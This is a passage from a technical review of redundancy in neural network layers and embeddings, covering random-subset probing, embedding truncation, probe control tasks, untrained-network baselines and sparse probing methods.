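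High CKA does not guarantee that a particular feature survives, because the directions of largest variance dominate the tables. In the six-neuron code with copies, any single neuron has a CKA of almost 1 with all six, since the shared background level accounts for nearly all the variance, but it barely helps to detect a dog. Nanda and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. CKA rose in much the same way on images from all four datasets, while the accuracy curves differed widely, so they relied on accuracy for their other comparisons.

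One of those comparisons was between k random neurons and the top k principal components. Probes on random neurons did worse at small k, but the two curves were close above about 20% of the layer's width. Probes on the bottom k components, which have the least variance, did much worse. Nanda and colleagues conclude that a large enough random subset captures about as much variation as k dimensions can. The closeness of the curves is weak evidence for this on tasks where both have flattened by 20%. The gap below 20% is more informative because it shows that the top components hold the useful information in fewer coordinates than random neurons do.

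### What changes the amount of redundancy

Adversarial training had one of the clearest effects. In this method, an algorithm alters each training image slightly in the way most likely to cause an error, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. Networks trained this way needed fewer random neurons on all four tasks. The effect was stronger when the training limited the total size of the alteration than when it limited the change to each pixel.

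Nanda and colleagues also compared two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1k with versions trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k. The versions trained on ImageNet-21k were more redundant, but how much more depended on the task.

A test of the effect of width used versions of ResNet50 with narrower penultimate layers. Narrower layers were less redundant. The narrowest layer had eight neurons and needed about 90% of them (seven or eight) to come close to its full accuracy.

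Dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, and DeCov, which penalises correlation between neurons, both discourage neurons from depending on one another. Nanda and colleagues expected both to spread information more widely, but the curves stayed nearly the same for dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 and for DeCov. The prediction is less obvious for DeCov, because its penalty should discourage copies of a neuron, which are correlated. If ResNet50's redundancy came from exact copies, an effective penalty would have reduced it. Redundancy could survive the penalty in a layer that mixes a moderate number of patterns over many neurons, because the correlations there are weak to begin with.

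Nanda and colleagues suggest that diffuse redundancy may be inevitable in a wide enough layer. The width experiment supports this for ResNet50, but it doesn't explain why two networks of the same width can differ as much as ResNet50 and WideResNet50-2 do on CIFAR100. The pattern also held on harder tasks, including ImageNet and Places365, a set of scene photographs. It held in ResNet50's middle layers too. The curves for the earlier of these layers flattened especially quickly but at lower accuracy, and a curve can flatten early simply because a linear probe can read little from the layer.

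As Nanda and colleagues removed neurons, the probe lost accuracy mainly on a few classes. They measured this unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the probe is equally accurate on every class and rises as the accuracies become more unequal. The coefficient rose in every network they compared. With the smallest subsets, the probe gave nearly the same answer for most images.

This could happen because the layer represents some classes weakly throughout, in which case the same classes would lose accuracy in every draw. Alternatively, each vulnerable class may depend on a few neurons, and different classes would then lose accuracy in different draws. The Gini coefficient can be identical in both cases, so only a class-by-class comparison between draws can show whether some classes have a local code inside a layer that looks diffuse on average.

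### Half of a text embedding

Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, ran a similar test on six text encoders, whose embeddings have between 384 and 4,096 dimensions. They used 12 classification tasks, such as recognising the sentiment of a review, and 14 retrieval tasks, which use a query's embedding to find relevant documents. They drew ten random subsets of dimensions at each size.

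With half the dimensions, the six encoders kept 95.4% to 98.2% of their classification scores and 87.3% to 99.6% of their retrieval scores. Takeshita and colleagues summarise this as a loss of less than 10%, but one encoder, Contriever, lost 12.7% on retrieval.

Percentages of the original accuracy can make a small subset look more informative than it is, because guessing also gets some answers right. On a task with two equally common classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy, which is 59% of an original accuracy of 85%.

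Only the classification tasks use a trained probe. The retrieval tasks rank documents by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's, with no new weights fitted after dimensions are removed. Retrieval is therefore a stricter test in one respect, because a feature that is still present in the remaining dimensions can make the ranking worse if its weight is wrong.

Sampling theory explains why rankings can still stay much the same when only some dimensions are used. If we ignore the rescaling in cosine similarity, the margin by which a relevant document outscores another is the sum of one contribution from each dimension. Estimating this margin from a random fraction p of the dimensions gives an error proportional to √((1 − p)/p). This factor is 1 for half the dimensions, 2 for a fifth and 3 for a tenth. If many dimensions make small contributions, the margin is large compared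 with the error and the ranking changes little. If one dimension supplies most of the margin, the ranking depends on whether the sample includes that dimension.

Principal components did better than random dimensions in 10 of the 12 comparisons at half size. Random dimensions did better in retrieval with Contriever, where they kept 87.3% and components kept 77.3%, and in retrieval with E5-large (95.9% and 90.6%). Takeshita and colleagues fitted the components to sentences from a different kind of dataset, which may have hurt the components' performance in retrieval.

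### Do many dimensions do harm?

Takeshita and colleagues reject redundancy, the obvious explanation for these results. They trained encoders from two language models, T5 and BERT, and saved copies at intervals. For each copy they calculated the average correlation between dimensions and two measures of how evenly the embeddings fill the available space. None of the three correlated strongly with the share of performance that half-size embeddings kept. The coefficients ranged from −0.47 to 0.45, and for each measure they had opposite signs in the two models.

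This test could easily have missed a real relationship. The T5 encoder kept between about 98% and 102% of its performance throughout training, so there was almost no variation to explain. Average correlation is also a poor measure of the relevant redundancy. It was about 0.09 in the T5 encoder. If that figure ignores the sign of each correlation, a layer whose dimensions are random mixtures of about 75 equally strong, independent patterns should have about the same average. A few hundred random dimensions of such a layer would contain all of its information.

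Takeshita and colleagues propose instead that many dimensions lower performance. They removed one dimension at a time and called it "degrading" if the average score went up. They argue that random removal does little damage because it discards harmful dimensions along with helpful ones.

| Encoder | Dimensions | Degrading for retrieval | Degrading for classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 768 | 595 (77%) | 246 (32%) |
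| Contriever | 768 | 498 (65%) | 398 (52%) |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 308 (30%) | 430 (42%) |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 2,652 (65%) | 1,932 (47%) |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 117 (30%) | 182 (47%) |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 204 (27%) | 277 (36%) |

Removing any one dimension has a tiny effect, however. E5-large's classification score stayed between roughly 0.7140 and 0.7146 whichever dimension was removed. Each removal moves a few borderline examples across a decision boundary, correcting some and misclassifying others. If no dimension had a real effect, about half the removals would raise the score, which is close to the average share of degrading dimensions for retrieval, 49%.

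Shares as far from half as 77% or 27% are also weak evidence of real harm, because every removal is compared with the same original score. If the full embedding happens to get unusually many borderline examples right, most removals will lower the score, and the reverse is true if it happens to get many wrong.

A harmful dimension should be degrading across many tasks, so overlap between tasks could help distinguish harmful dimensions from noise. Takeshita and colleagues report that more than 20% of MPNet's dimensions were degrading in five of 13 retrieval datasets, and that no dimension of any encoder was degrading in all 13. Chance could produce the same pattern. If each dimension had an independent 40% chance of counting as degrading in each dataset, 22% of them would be degrading in exactly five datasets and almost none in all 13.

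They also removed the degrading dimensions together. Sentence-T5's retrieval score rose above its original level, and Contriever's fell more slowly than when they cut dimensions from the end. But they had chosen the dimensions by their effect on the same benchmark's scores, and they describe no held-out data. Dimensions whose removal happened to help on certain queries will tend to look harmful when tested on those queries again. Choosing the dimensions on half the queries and scoring the result on the other half would show whether removing them also helps on new queries.

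The evidence that a few dimensions are harmful is better for E5-Mistral. Takeshita and colleagues identified 32 of its dimensions by their extreme values, without looking at performance. Removing these gave a retrieval score of 0.651, while removing 32 others gave 0.626 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0006. But 32 dimensions are less than 1% of the embedding, and the other five encoders didn't show this effect.

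Removing dimensions one at a time is the wrong way to rule out redundancy. For classification with E5-large, the dimensions that help outnumber those that harm by 164. Even if each dimension changed the score by 0.0002, their net effect would be about 0.03, whereas removing every dimension would reduce the classifier to guessing. The individual effects don't add up to the total because the remaining dimensions make up for any single loss, as they do in the code with copies. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test combinations of dimensions.

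*Learning to Select* (2026) gives some support to a weaker version of their idea. It describes a system that predicts which dimensions matter for each query. Retrieval worked best with roughly 20% to 40% of the dimensions, and using more than half helped little and sometimes made results slightly worse. A dimension that is irrelevant to one query can add noise to that query's ranking and still be useful for another.

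### Classification survives on fewer dimensions than retrieval

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, removed dimensions much more severely and reached a different explanation. They studied encoders that take an instruction along with the text, so the same sentence gets one embedding for classification and another for retrieval. They mostly kept the first d dimensions, and found no important difference when they kept d random ones instead.

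Classification was the most robust to removing dimensions. The encoders gte-Qwen2 and SFR-2 lost very little with just eight dimensions (about 0.2% of the total). With two dimensions, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.34, slightly more than E5-large's 75.69 with all 1,024 of its dimensions. Clustering was the next most robust, with gte-Qwen2 losing about 0.8 points at 128 dimensions and E5-large about 13. Retrieval and sentence similarity scores fell more steadily, although gte-Qwen2 lost only about 1.5 points on retrieval with 512 of its 3,584 dimensions.

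The result with eight dimensions is stronger evidence of diffuse redundancy than any result with half an embedding. If some of gte-Qwen2's 3,584 dimensions held exact copies of a feature and the rest held nothing about it, about 1,120 would have to be copies for 95% of random sets of eight to include one. Instructing the model to classify reviews by sentiment seems to spread the answer over a large part of the vector.

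Tsukagoshi and Sasano link this robustness to low intrinsic dimension. They embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts with the instructions for each kind of task. For gte-Qwen2, the estimated dimension was 22 with classification instructions, 11 with clustering instructions, and 32 to 38 with retrieval and sentence similarity instructions. The texts and the network were the same throughout, so the instructions must have caused the difference.

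This link is only partly convincing. The estimate was lower for clustering than for classification in all five encoders for which they compared instructions, yet classification held up better under larger cuts. Their estimator is also one of the nearest-neighbour methods that Schulte and Rügamer found unreliable.

Differences between the tasks could explain much of the ordering. Four of the five classification tasks have only two classes, so a single direction can be enough to separate them. Classification also uses a newly trained probe, while retrieval uses the remaining dimensions as they are. Isolating the effect of the embedding would require keeping the task and the readout fixed and changing only the instruction.

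In a follow-up, *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) tested four of the same encoders and a newer one, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and found the same contrast between tasks. They combined truncation with quantization, which stores each value in fewer bits. When they kept the first 32 dimensions of gte-Qwen2 and stored each in two bits instead of 32, the encoder retained 97.8% of its score on classification, 92.9% on clustering and 87.1% on sentence similarity, but only 48.0% on retrieval. With 512 dimensions at two bits each, it retained 96.0% on retrieval.

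Their most extreme setting also shows how much guessing can contribute to a classification score. They cut the embeddings of an encoder called Nomic to two dimensions of one bit each, which leaves only four possible embeddings. Nomic still kept 63.5% of its original classification score, but only 0.4% of its retrieval score.

### Training that puts information first

Some encoders are designed for truncation. Matryoshka Representation Learning, named after nested Russian dolls, trains an embedding so that its opening stretch is useful by itself. The training loss adds up the task's usual loss L at several lengths m:

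total loss = Σₘ cₘ · L(first m dimensions)

where cₘ is the weight given to each length. With lengths of 64, 128, 256, 512 and 768, the first 64 dimensions contribute to all five terms and the last 256 to only one. Training therefore pushes the most widely useful information towards the front. Ordinary training has no such preference, so cutting an ordinary embedding from the end is much like taking one random draw.

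Nanda and colleagues found substantial diffuse redundancy in a Matryoshka-trained ResNet50, so a probe can also do well on random subsets of its neurons, even though the training optimised only subsets that start at the layer's first neuron. When very few neurons were kept, the first neurons of this network beat random subsets from the other networks, but ordinary networks soon caught up as the subsets grew.

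In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison of text encoders. They trained two encoders from each of five language models on the same data, one with the Matryoshka loss and one without. They then removed the last dimensions of the embeddings from all ten encoders. They call this "random truncation", although the dimensions are not chosen at random.

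The ordinary encoders did better in almost every comparison until the cut reached about 80%. Beyond that point, the Matryoshka encoders did better by a growing margin. Their early dimensions also varied much more from text to text, as expected if training had packed more information into them.

Takeshita and colleagues also compared eight public encoders, including Qwen3-Embedding and EmbeddingGemma, which use Matryoshka training. Among the larger models, with about four billion parameters, they found no difference in robustness between those trained with and without this method. Kisako and colleagues report a similar result under a storage limit of 1% of the original size. Nomic, a Matryoshka encoder, kept 66.0% of its retrieval score, while gte-Qwen2, a non-Matryoshka encoder, kept 96.0%. However, Nomic has far fewer dimensions, 768 against 3,584, so the same percentage leaves it with a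 much smaller vector.

### Random neurons inside language models

Training shapes embeddings for comparison and classification. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) instead tests random subsets of a language model's internal neurons. Its linear probe uses neurons in the feed-forward layers to detect factual hallucinations, which are false statements that the model presents as fact. For each set size from 4 to 256, the paper compares its highest-ranked neurons with 250 random sets drawn from the same layers in the same proportions.

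On the TriviaQA question set, the chosen neurons beat the random average in every model and at every set size, most clearly when the sets were very small. In another comparison, using a Qwen model, the chosen neurons never beat the random average and mostly stayed within one standard deviation of it. Diffuse redundancy would produce this result, but so would a poor ranking of the neurons. The large number of random draws, compared with five or ten in the other studies, gives a usable estimate of how well random sets do.

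### Four blocks with no neurons in common

Two random halves of a layer share about half their neurons, so a few important neurons can contribute to the success of both. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, avoided this overlap by dividing each layer in advance into four blocks with no neurons in common. Shu says that a layer has "shared encoding" of a feature if each block contains recognisable information about it. A distributed code can fail this test, because the blocks may hold fragments that are useful only in combination.

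For image models, Shu blended a faint texture into only the background of bird photographs and recorded how the layer's values changed. After subtracting the average change for that texture, Shu estimated 16 coordinates of the change from one block and, separately, from the other three. The two estimates should agree better when they come from the same photograph than from different photographs with the same texture.

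They did so for every block, on 1,024 new photographs. Cosine agreement was higher for matching photographs by 0.56 to 0.60 in one layer of ResNet-18, by 0.40 to 0.42 in a later layer, and by 0.87 to 0.88 in a vision transformer. The 16 coordinates covered only 42%, 14% and 49% of the change in those three layers, so the blocks may not share the rest.

The language test used Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Shu used one form of question to fit a direction to indicate whether two named people have the same attribute, then tested it on new names with another form of question. In both models, each of the four blocks ranked the cases perfectly for all 256 pairs of names.

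A perfect score from each quarter rules out a code in which one neuron, or one block, holds all the information, but it does not show that the information is everywhere. If 20 exact copies of the information were scattered at random over the layer, all four blocks would contain at least one copy about 99% of the time. Perfect scores also make it impossible to tell whether a quarter of the layer is any worse than the whole.

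Shu tested a fainter signal by tinting small patches of background slightly warmer or cooler. Probes on the four blocks of a ResNet-18 identified the tint in only 56% to 61% of 442 photographs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

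## Checks on the probe: shuffled labels, untrained networks and sample size

A probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. It may have memorised its training examples, the answer may be easy to read from the raw input, or guessing may get most answers right. A probe can also do badly on a full layer because it had too few examples to fit so many weights, which makes small subsets look good by comparison. Each problem has its own control.

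### Random labels for words

Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "past-tense verb". Many words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe that can identify a word could memorise its tag, even if the representation contained nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do this. They gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. If "cat" was assigned "past-tense verb", it had that tag in every sentence. They then trained a new probe to predict the random tags from the same representations. These tags follow no rule, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag.

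Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
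| Linear, limited to ten weighted sums | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The linear probe also memorised many words, but limiting it to ten weighted sums of the neurons reduced this memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Smaller training sets and a penalty on large weights could also raise selectivity, but dropout did not do so reliably.

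Removing neurons also reduces the number of parameters in a linear probe. For 45 tags, the number falls from 92,205 with 2,048 neurons to 9,270 with 205. If the probe's accuracy on the full layer comes partly from memorising words, that part may shrink as neurons are removed, so it helps to run the control task at every subset size. Accuracy that stays flat on the real task while falling on the control task is better evidence of a redundant feature than flat accuracy on the real task alone.

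The nearest published example is Antverg and Belinkov's *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021). They measured selectivity for probes on up to 150 of the 768 neurons in a layer, including neurons in random order, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. They used a linear probe and a Gaussian probe, which assumes that the neuron values for each label follow a bell-shaped distribution. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the linear probe was more selective whatever their order. But in some combinations the Gaussian probe was more accurate on random neurons than the linear probe was on its own highest-ranked neurons. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to memorisation, so the height of a subset curve can depend on the type of probe as well as on the neurons.

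Selectivity also has problems. In real tagging, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task each word has only one tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal solution to a control task is therefore a pure memoriser. The control score also depends on the representation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Hewitt and Liang found that the linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer. Selectivity is therefore easiest to interpret when the probes being compared use the same layer.

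A control task for photographs needs groups of images that can share a random label. To test a "cat or dog" probe, for example, we could randomly assign whole breeds to two classes. If the probe could learn to separate these classes as well as it separates cats from dogs, it might be recognising breeds rather than anything common to all dogs. A simpler check is to shuffle the label of every photograph separately. No probe can then beat guessing on new photographs, except by luck, so a score well above chance points to a mistake such as test images in the training set.

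### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights can preserve much of its input. Each neuron in its first layer computes a random weighted sum, and if there are at least as many independent sums as input values, we can solve for the input exactly. A nonlinear function such as ReLU discards part of each sum, but other neurons often retain that information. The nonlinearity can also help a linear probe, because a straight boundary between random nonlinear features can be a curved boundary between the original inputs. Alain and Bengio saw this in a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, where the random features reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

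Language models show the same effect. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained LSTMs, an older type of language network, with an untrained one. When the probe was trained on all the labelled data, the best trained model beat the untrained one by only 3 percentage points on part-of-speech tags and 8 on a finer set of 1,327 grammatical categories. With 1% of the data, the untrained network fell below every trained model, and even below the simple rule of giving each word its most common tag. The best trained model's accuracy dropped by only 2 points on part-of-speech tags and 9 on the finer categories.

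Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network preserved the identities of neighbouring words, so that a probe with enough examples could memorise combinations of words and their tags. They tested this by training probes to name the neighbouring words, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, which made memorisation easier, but Hewitt and Liang found a similarly small gap with a linear probe. Its accuracy was 96.3% on an untrained LSTM running on ELMo's word vectors and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer.

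Random subsets of an untrained layer should do well too. If the weights of all its neurons are drawn independently from the same distribution, k neurons chosen at random are statistically equivalent to an untrained layer built with only k neurons. Any redundancy must then be diffuse, because no neuron differs systematically from the others. If an untrained ResNet50 gave the same flat curve as a trained one, at a similar accuracy, the images and the width of the layer could be enough to explain the flatness. The curve would then not be evidence of how training arranges features.

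No published study appears to have run the untrained-network control on subset curves. Nanda and colleagues compared random neurons with principal components and random projections of trained layers, but not with an untrained network. Running this control would directly test their suggestion that diffuse redundancy is inevitable in any wide enough layer.

### Predicting the neurons from the feature

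In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (October 2026), Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt compared trained and untrained image networks. They generated 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two visual styles and recorded 12 factors for each scene, the coordinates of four people and two animals. They used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict these factors from a network's representation. R² is the share of the factors' variance that the prediction explains in new scenes.

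The probe reached an R² of 0.91 on DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer with 768 values in its summary vector, and 0.66 on the same network with random weights. On ResNet-50's layer of 2,048 neurons, it did slightly better with the untrained network (0.95) than with the trained one (0.93). Kutluozen and colleagues left ResNet-50 out of their main counts because its normalisation layers complicate the untrained version. A linear regression on the raw pixels of the scenes, shrunk to 32 × 32, reached 0.995, so even very high probe accuracy here is not evidence that a network learned anything.

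They also prove that, with enough random features, a linear model can predict any sufficiently smooth target. Their bound on the average squared error is proportional to 1/d for d features. Keeping a random fifth of the features multiplies the bound by five, but if the bound is already tiny, accuracy hardly changes. In a simulation with two factors, an untrained network's R² came close to 1 at a width of about 100 neurons and stayed there up to 1,024. The simulation narrowed an earlier layer too, so this is not quite a subset curve, but it is the closest result to the missing control and suggests that an untrained layer can look diffusely redundant.

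Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also ran the regression in reverse, predicting all the neurons from the factors:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − (Wz + m)‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

Here z holds the factors, W and m are the fitted weights and offsets, and E is the average over inputs. R²_rev is the share of the layer's total variance that a linear function of the factors explains. In the six-neuron code with copies, a probe on all six neurons detects dogs perfectly, but R²_rev is only about 0.001 because the background level causes nearly all the variance.

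For DINOv3-B/16, R²_rev was 0.18 after training and 0.02 with random weights, a much larger ratio than in the forward direction. A linear combination of 12 factors can explain no more variance than the top 12 principal components. Averaged over the two styles, the trained network reached 0.31 of that maximum and the untrained one 0.04. On celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, two trained networks reached 0.28 to 0.36 of the maximum and their untrained versions 0.07 to 0.11. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that training aligns more of the layer's variance with the factors, although most of what the layer represents remains unrelated to them.

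A high reverse score does not prove that a network has learned anything either. On the cartoon scenes, raw pixels reached 0.42 of their maximum, more than DINOv3's summary vector. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes on a plain background, R²_rev was 0.09 for the trained DINOv3 and 0.61 for the untrained one. Position and size account for much of the pixel variance in such images, and an untrained network's representation can stay close to its input.

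The reverse score, R²_rev, also does not measure how many neurons carry a feature. It is an average of the neurons' separate scores, weighted by their variance, so one neuron with a very large variance could account for all of it. Reporting the separate scores would show whether a few neurons are strongly related to the feature or many are weakly related to it.

### Too few examples for too many neurons

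Kutluozen and colleagues measured a forward R² of 0.66 for the untrained DINOv3 when they chose the penalty by cross-validation, but only 0.33 when they used a fixed penalty. Untrained features varied much less than trained ones, so the probe needed larger weights, which the fixed penalty suppressed.

A fixed penalty also puts small subsets at a disadvantage. If k neurons carry equal copies of a feature and the probe needs their weights to add up to c, the smallest sum of squared weights is k(c/k)² = c²/k. A probe on a fifth of the neurons therefore incurs five times the penalty for the same score, which can hide redundancy. Limited training data instead favours small subsets, because a probe on 2,048 neurons can overfit where a probe on 200 does not.

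A standard approximation from discriminant analysis shows how much this can matter. If a probe without a penalty learns from T examples, half from each class, then for k < T its accuracy on new inputs is about

Φ( (d′/2) · √[ (1 − k/T) / (1 + 4k/(T·d′²)) ] )

where d′ is again the true distance between the classes in standard deviations. The term 4k/(T·d′²) comes from errors in estimating each neuron's average, and k/T comes from errors in estimating the correlations between neurons.

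Suppose each of 2,048 neurons carries faint evidence of a dog (μ/σ = 0.05) with independent noise. Each neuron then adds evidence that the others lack, so accuracy should keep rising as neurons are added, up to all 2,048.

| Training examples | 410 neurons | 1,024 neurons | 2,048 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 64% | 68% | 65% |
| 4,000 | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 76% | 83% |
| 50,000 | 69% | 78% | 86% |
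| Unlimited | 69% | 79% | 87% |

With 2,500 examples, a probe on a random fifth of the neurons does almost as well as one on the whole layer, and a probe on half the layer does better. A researcher who saw only that row could report diffuse redundancy in a layer where every neuron matters. Even with 2,500 examples, a strong penalty on the probe's weights would reveal most of the difference between the fifth and the whole layer, because it would make the weights roughly proportional to the difference between the class averages. Accuracy would then be 65% with 410 neurons and 81% with all of them.

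Accuracy can fall and then recover as neurons are added, a pattern called double descent. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) analyses least-squares predictors on randomly chosen features. Their test error peaks when the number of features is close to the number of training examples, then falls. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) explains that the effect depends on the number of examples relative to the complexity of the model. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023) cites earlier work in which an optimally chosen penalty removed the peak.

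Researchers can test whether limited data flattened the subset curve by repeating the whole curve at several training-set sizes and tuning the penalty separately for each subset size. If the probe on the full layer keeps improving with more examples after the probes on small subsets have stopped, the original curve was flat partly because of limited data. If the gap between the full layer and the small subsets remains small, the case for redundancy is stronger. Tuning has to use examples kept out of both the fitting and the final test.

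Nanda and colleagues used the same weight decay, a penalty of this kind, for every subset size. This may matter most for Flowers, whose standard training set has only 1,020 photographs. Half of ResNet50's layer is 1,024 neurons, and a least-squares probe would do worst when the number of neurons is about equal to the number of photographs. If they used that training set, overfitting might help explain why half the layer was apparently not enough for ResNet50. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because half the layer was enough for WideResNet50-2, whose layer is the same width, and their probes did not use least squares.

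### When guessing already scores well

To remove the contribution of guessing from a subset's relative score, subtract chance from both accuracies before dividing:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

| Feature | Chance | Full layer | Subset | Subset ÷ full | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equally common classes | 10% | 90% | 81% | 90% | 89% |
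| Present in half the inputs | 50% | 90% | 81% | 90% | 78% |
| Present in half the inputs, hard to read | 50% | 60% | 54% | 90% | 40% |
| Present in 5% of the inputs | 95% | 98% | 95% | 97% | 0% |

In the last row, a probe that always outputs "no" reaches 97% of the full layer's accuracy without using any neurons. The chance baseline must therefore be the best score available without the representation, which is usually the share of the most common class rather than one divided by the number of classes.

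Nanda and colleagues' measure DR uses the uncorrected ratio. The correction would change little on their four tasks, because each has at least ten classes, so guessing rarely succeeds. It matters much more for the two-class tasks common in tests of text embeddings. Corrected scores become unstable when the full layer barely beats chance. In the third row, an error of one percentage point in the subset's accuracy would shift the corrected score by ten.

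### An example with brain recordings

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) builds such controls into its definition of a feature. EEG records electrical activity at the scalp, and clinicians summarise it with standard measurements such as the power in a frequency band. The study tested 63 of these measurements in three models on five clinical tasks, giving 945 combinations. The experimenters trained linear probes to predict each measurement from each layer. They chose the penalty and the best layer on validation data, and kept each person's recordings in only one part of the data.

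A measurement counted as encoded only if its probe scored above a preset threshold and beat two controls by a preset margin. One control shuffled the measurements so that each recording was paired with the value from another, and the other replaced the measurements with Gaussian noise. Of the 945 combinations, 847 passed.

These controls can detect scores that arise by chance, but they can't show that the models encode the measurements because of training. All 63 measurements come directly from the raw recordings, so an untrained network might preserve many of them too.

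The study measures how much of a model's advantage a simple classifier can recover using only the measurements the model appears to rely on. It subtracts the score of a classifier trained on the same number of random features from both the simple classifier's score and the model's, then divides the first by the second. This correction has the same form as the one for chance. On average, the simple classifier recovered 79.3% of the advantage.

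### Controls for a subset experiment

- Run the same curve on an untrained copy of the network and, where practical, on the raw input.
- Repeat the curve with shuffled labels, and with random labels for whole groups of inputs such as words or breeds.
- Repeat it at several training-set sizes.
- Tune the penalty separately for each subset size, using examples kept out of the final test.
- Report accuracy corrected for chance alongside the raw figures.

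## Probes restricted to chosen neurons

Random subsets show how well typical neurons carry a feature. Sparse probing tests whether a few neurons carry it much better than the rest, by training a probe only on deliberately chosen neurons. If this probe does far better than probes trained on random neurons, the feature is concentrated, although other neurons may still carry it as well as the chosen ones.

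### Ways of choosing neurons

The simplest method scores each neuron separately. For a yes-or-no feature, the score can be the difference between the neuron's average value when the feature is present and when it is absent. The probe then uses the k neurons with the largest differences. This is fast, but it misses neurons that are useful only in combination. Suppose neuron 1 outputs a background level that varies between photographs, and neuron 2 outputs the same level plus 1 if the photograph shows a dog. Then h₂ − h₁ detects dogs perfectly, but neuron 1 ranks last because its average is the same for photographs with and without dogs.

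A second method trains a linear probe on the whole layer and ranks the neurons by the size of their weights. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, warn that these weights also depend on each neuron's variance, correlations between neurons and the probe's regularisation penalty. A neuron whose values are ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight to make the same contribution. Two copies of a neuron may split the weight that one would have had alone, and both can then rank below a less useful neuron that has no copy.

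An L1 penalty makes the choice during training. The probe minimises

loss + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This drives many weights to exactly zero, and the neurons with nonzero weights form the chosen set.

Greedy selection starts with no neurons and repeatedly adds the one that improves the score most. With an ordinary probe, choosing 50 of 768 neurons this way means training about 38,400 probes. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided the retraining with a Gaussian probe, which describes the representations for each value v of a feature by a mean μᵥ and a covariance matrix Σᵥ. The probability of v given a representation h is then

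p(v | h) = p(v) · N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ) / Σᵤ p(u) · N(h; μᵤ, Σᵤ)

where N is the Gaussian density and the sum in the denominator runs over all possible values u. To score a subset, one keeps only the entries of μᵥ and the rows and columns of Σᵥ that belong to its neurons. A single fit on the whole layer therefore covers every subset.

The most thorough method searches for the best possible set of k neurons. A layer of 2,048 neurons has about 7.6 × 10²¹ sets of eight, far too many to try. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used a cutting-plane algorithm, which calculates a lower bound on the loss of the untried sets and stops when none of them can beat the best set found. They still had to limit the search to 50 preselected neurons and one minute, and the algorithm often didn't finish in that time.

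### The concentration gap

The advantage of choosing can be written as

concentration gap at k = accuracy of the best k neurons − average accuracy of k random neurons

Both terms need to be measured with the same type of probe, newly trained on the neurons in question, and on test data that was not used to choose the neurons. If 2,048 neurons carry no information about a feature and a researcher picks the one with the highest accuracy on 200 examples, that neuron would score about 62% on those examples by luck alone, and the gap would appear to be 12 points.

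A large gap does not show whether other neurons could substitute for the chosen ones. Gurnee and colleagues note that a search for the smallest sufficient set can miss important neurons that duplicate those it has found, so finding them all requires removing neurons and searching again. Comparing the first set of k neurons with a second set, chosen after deleting the first, distinguishes the main cases.

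| | Second set much worse | Second set about as good |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap | Concentrated | Concentrated but duplicated |
| Small gap | Rare: k may be too large a share of the layer | Diffuse, if accuracy is high |

The next table shows examples for k = 10 in a layer of 2,048 neurons, with a feature present in half the inputs. In the last row, the feature raises every neuron's average by one standard deviation, with independent noise.

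| Code | Best 10 | Random 10 | Gap | Next best 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One perfect neuron | 100% | 50% | 50 points | 50% |
| 50 perfect copies | 100% | 61% | 39 points | 100% |
| Every neuron equally informative | 94% | 94% | 0 | 94% |

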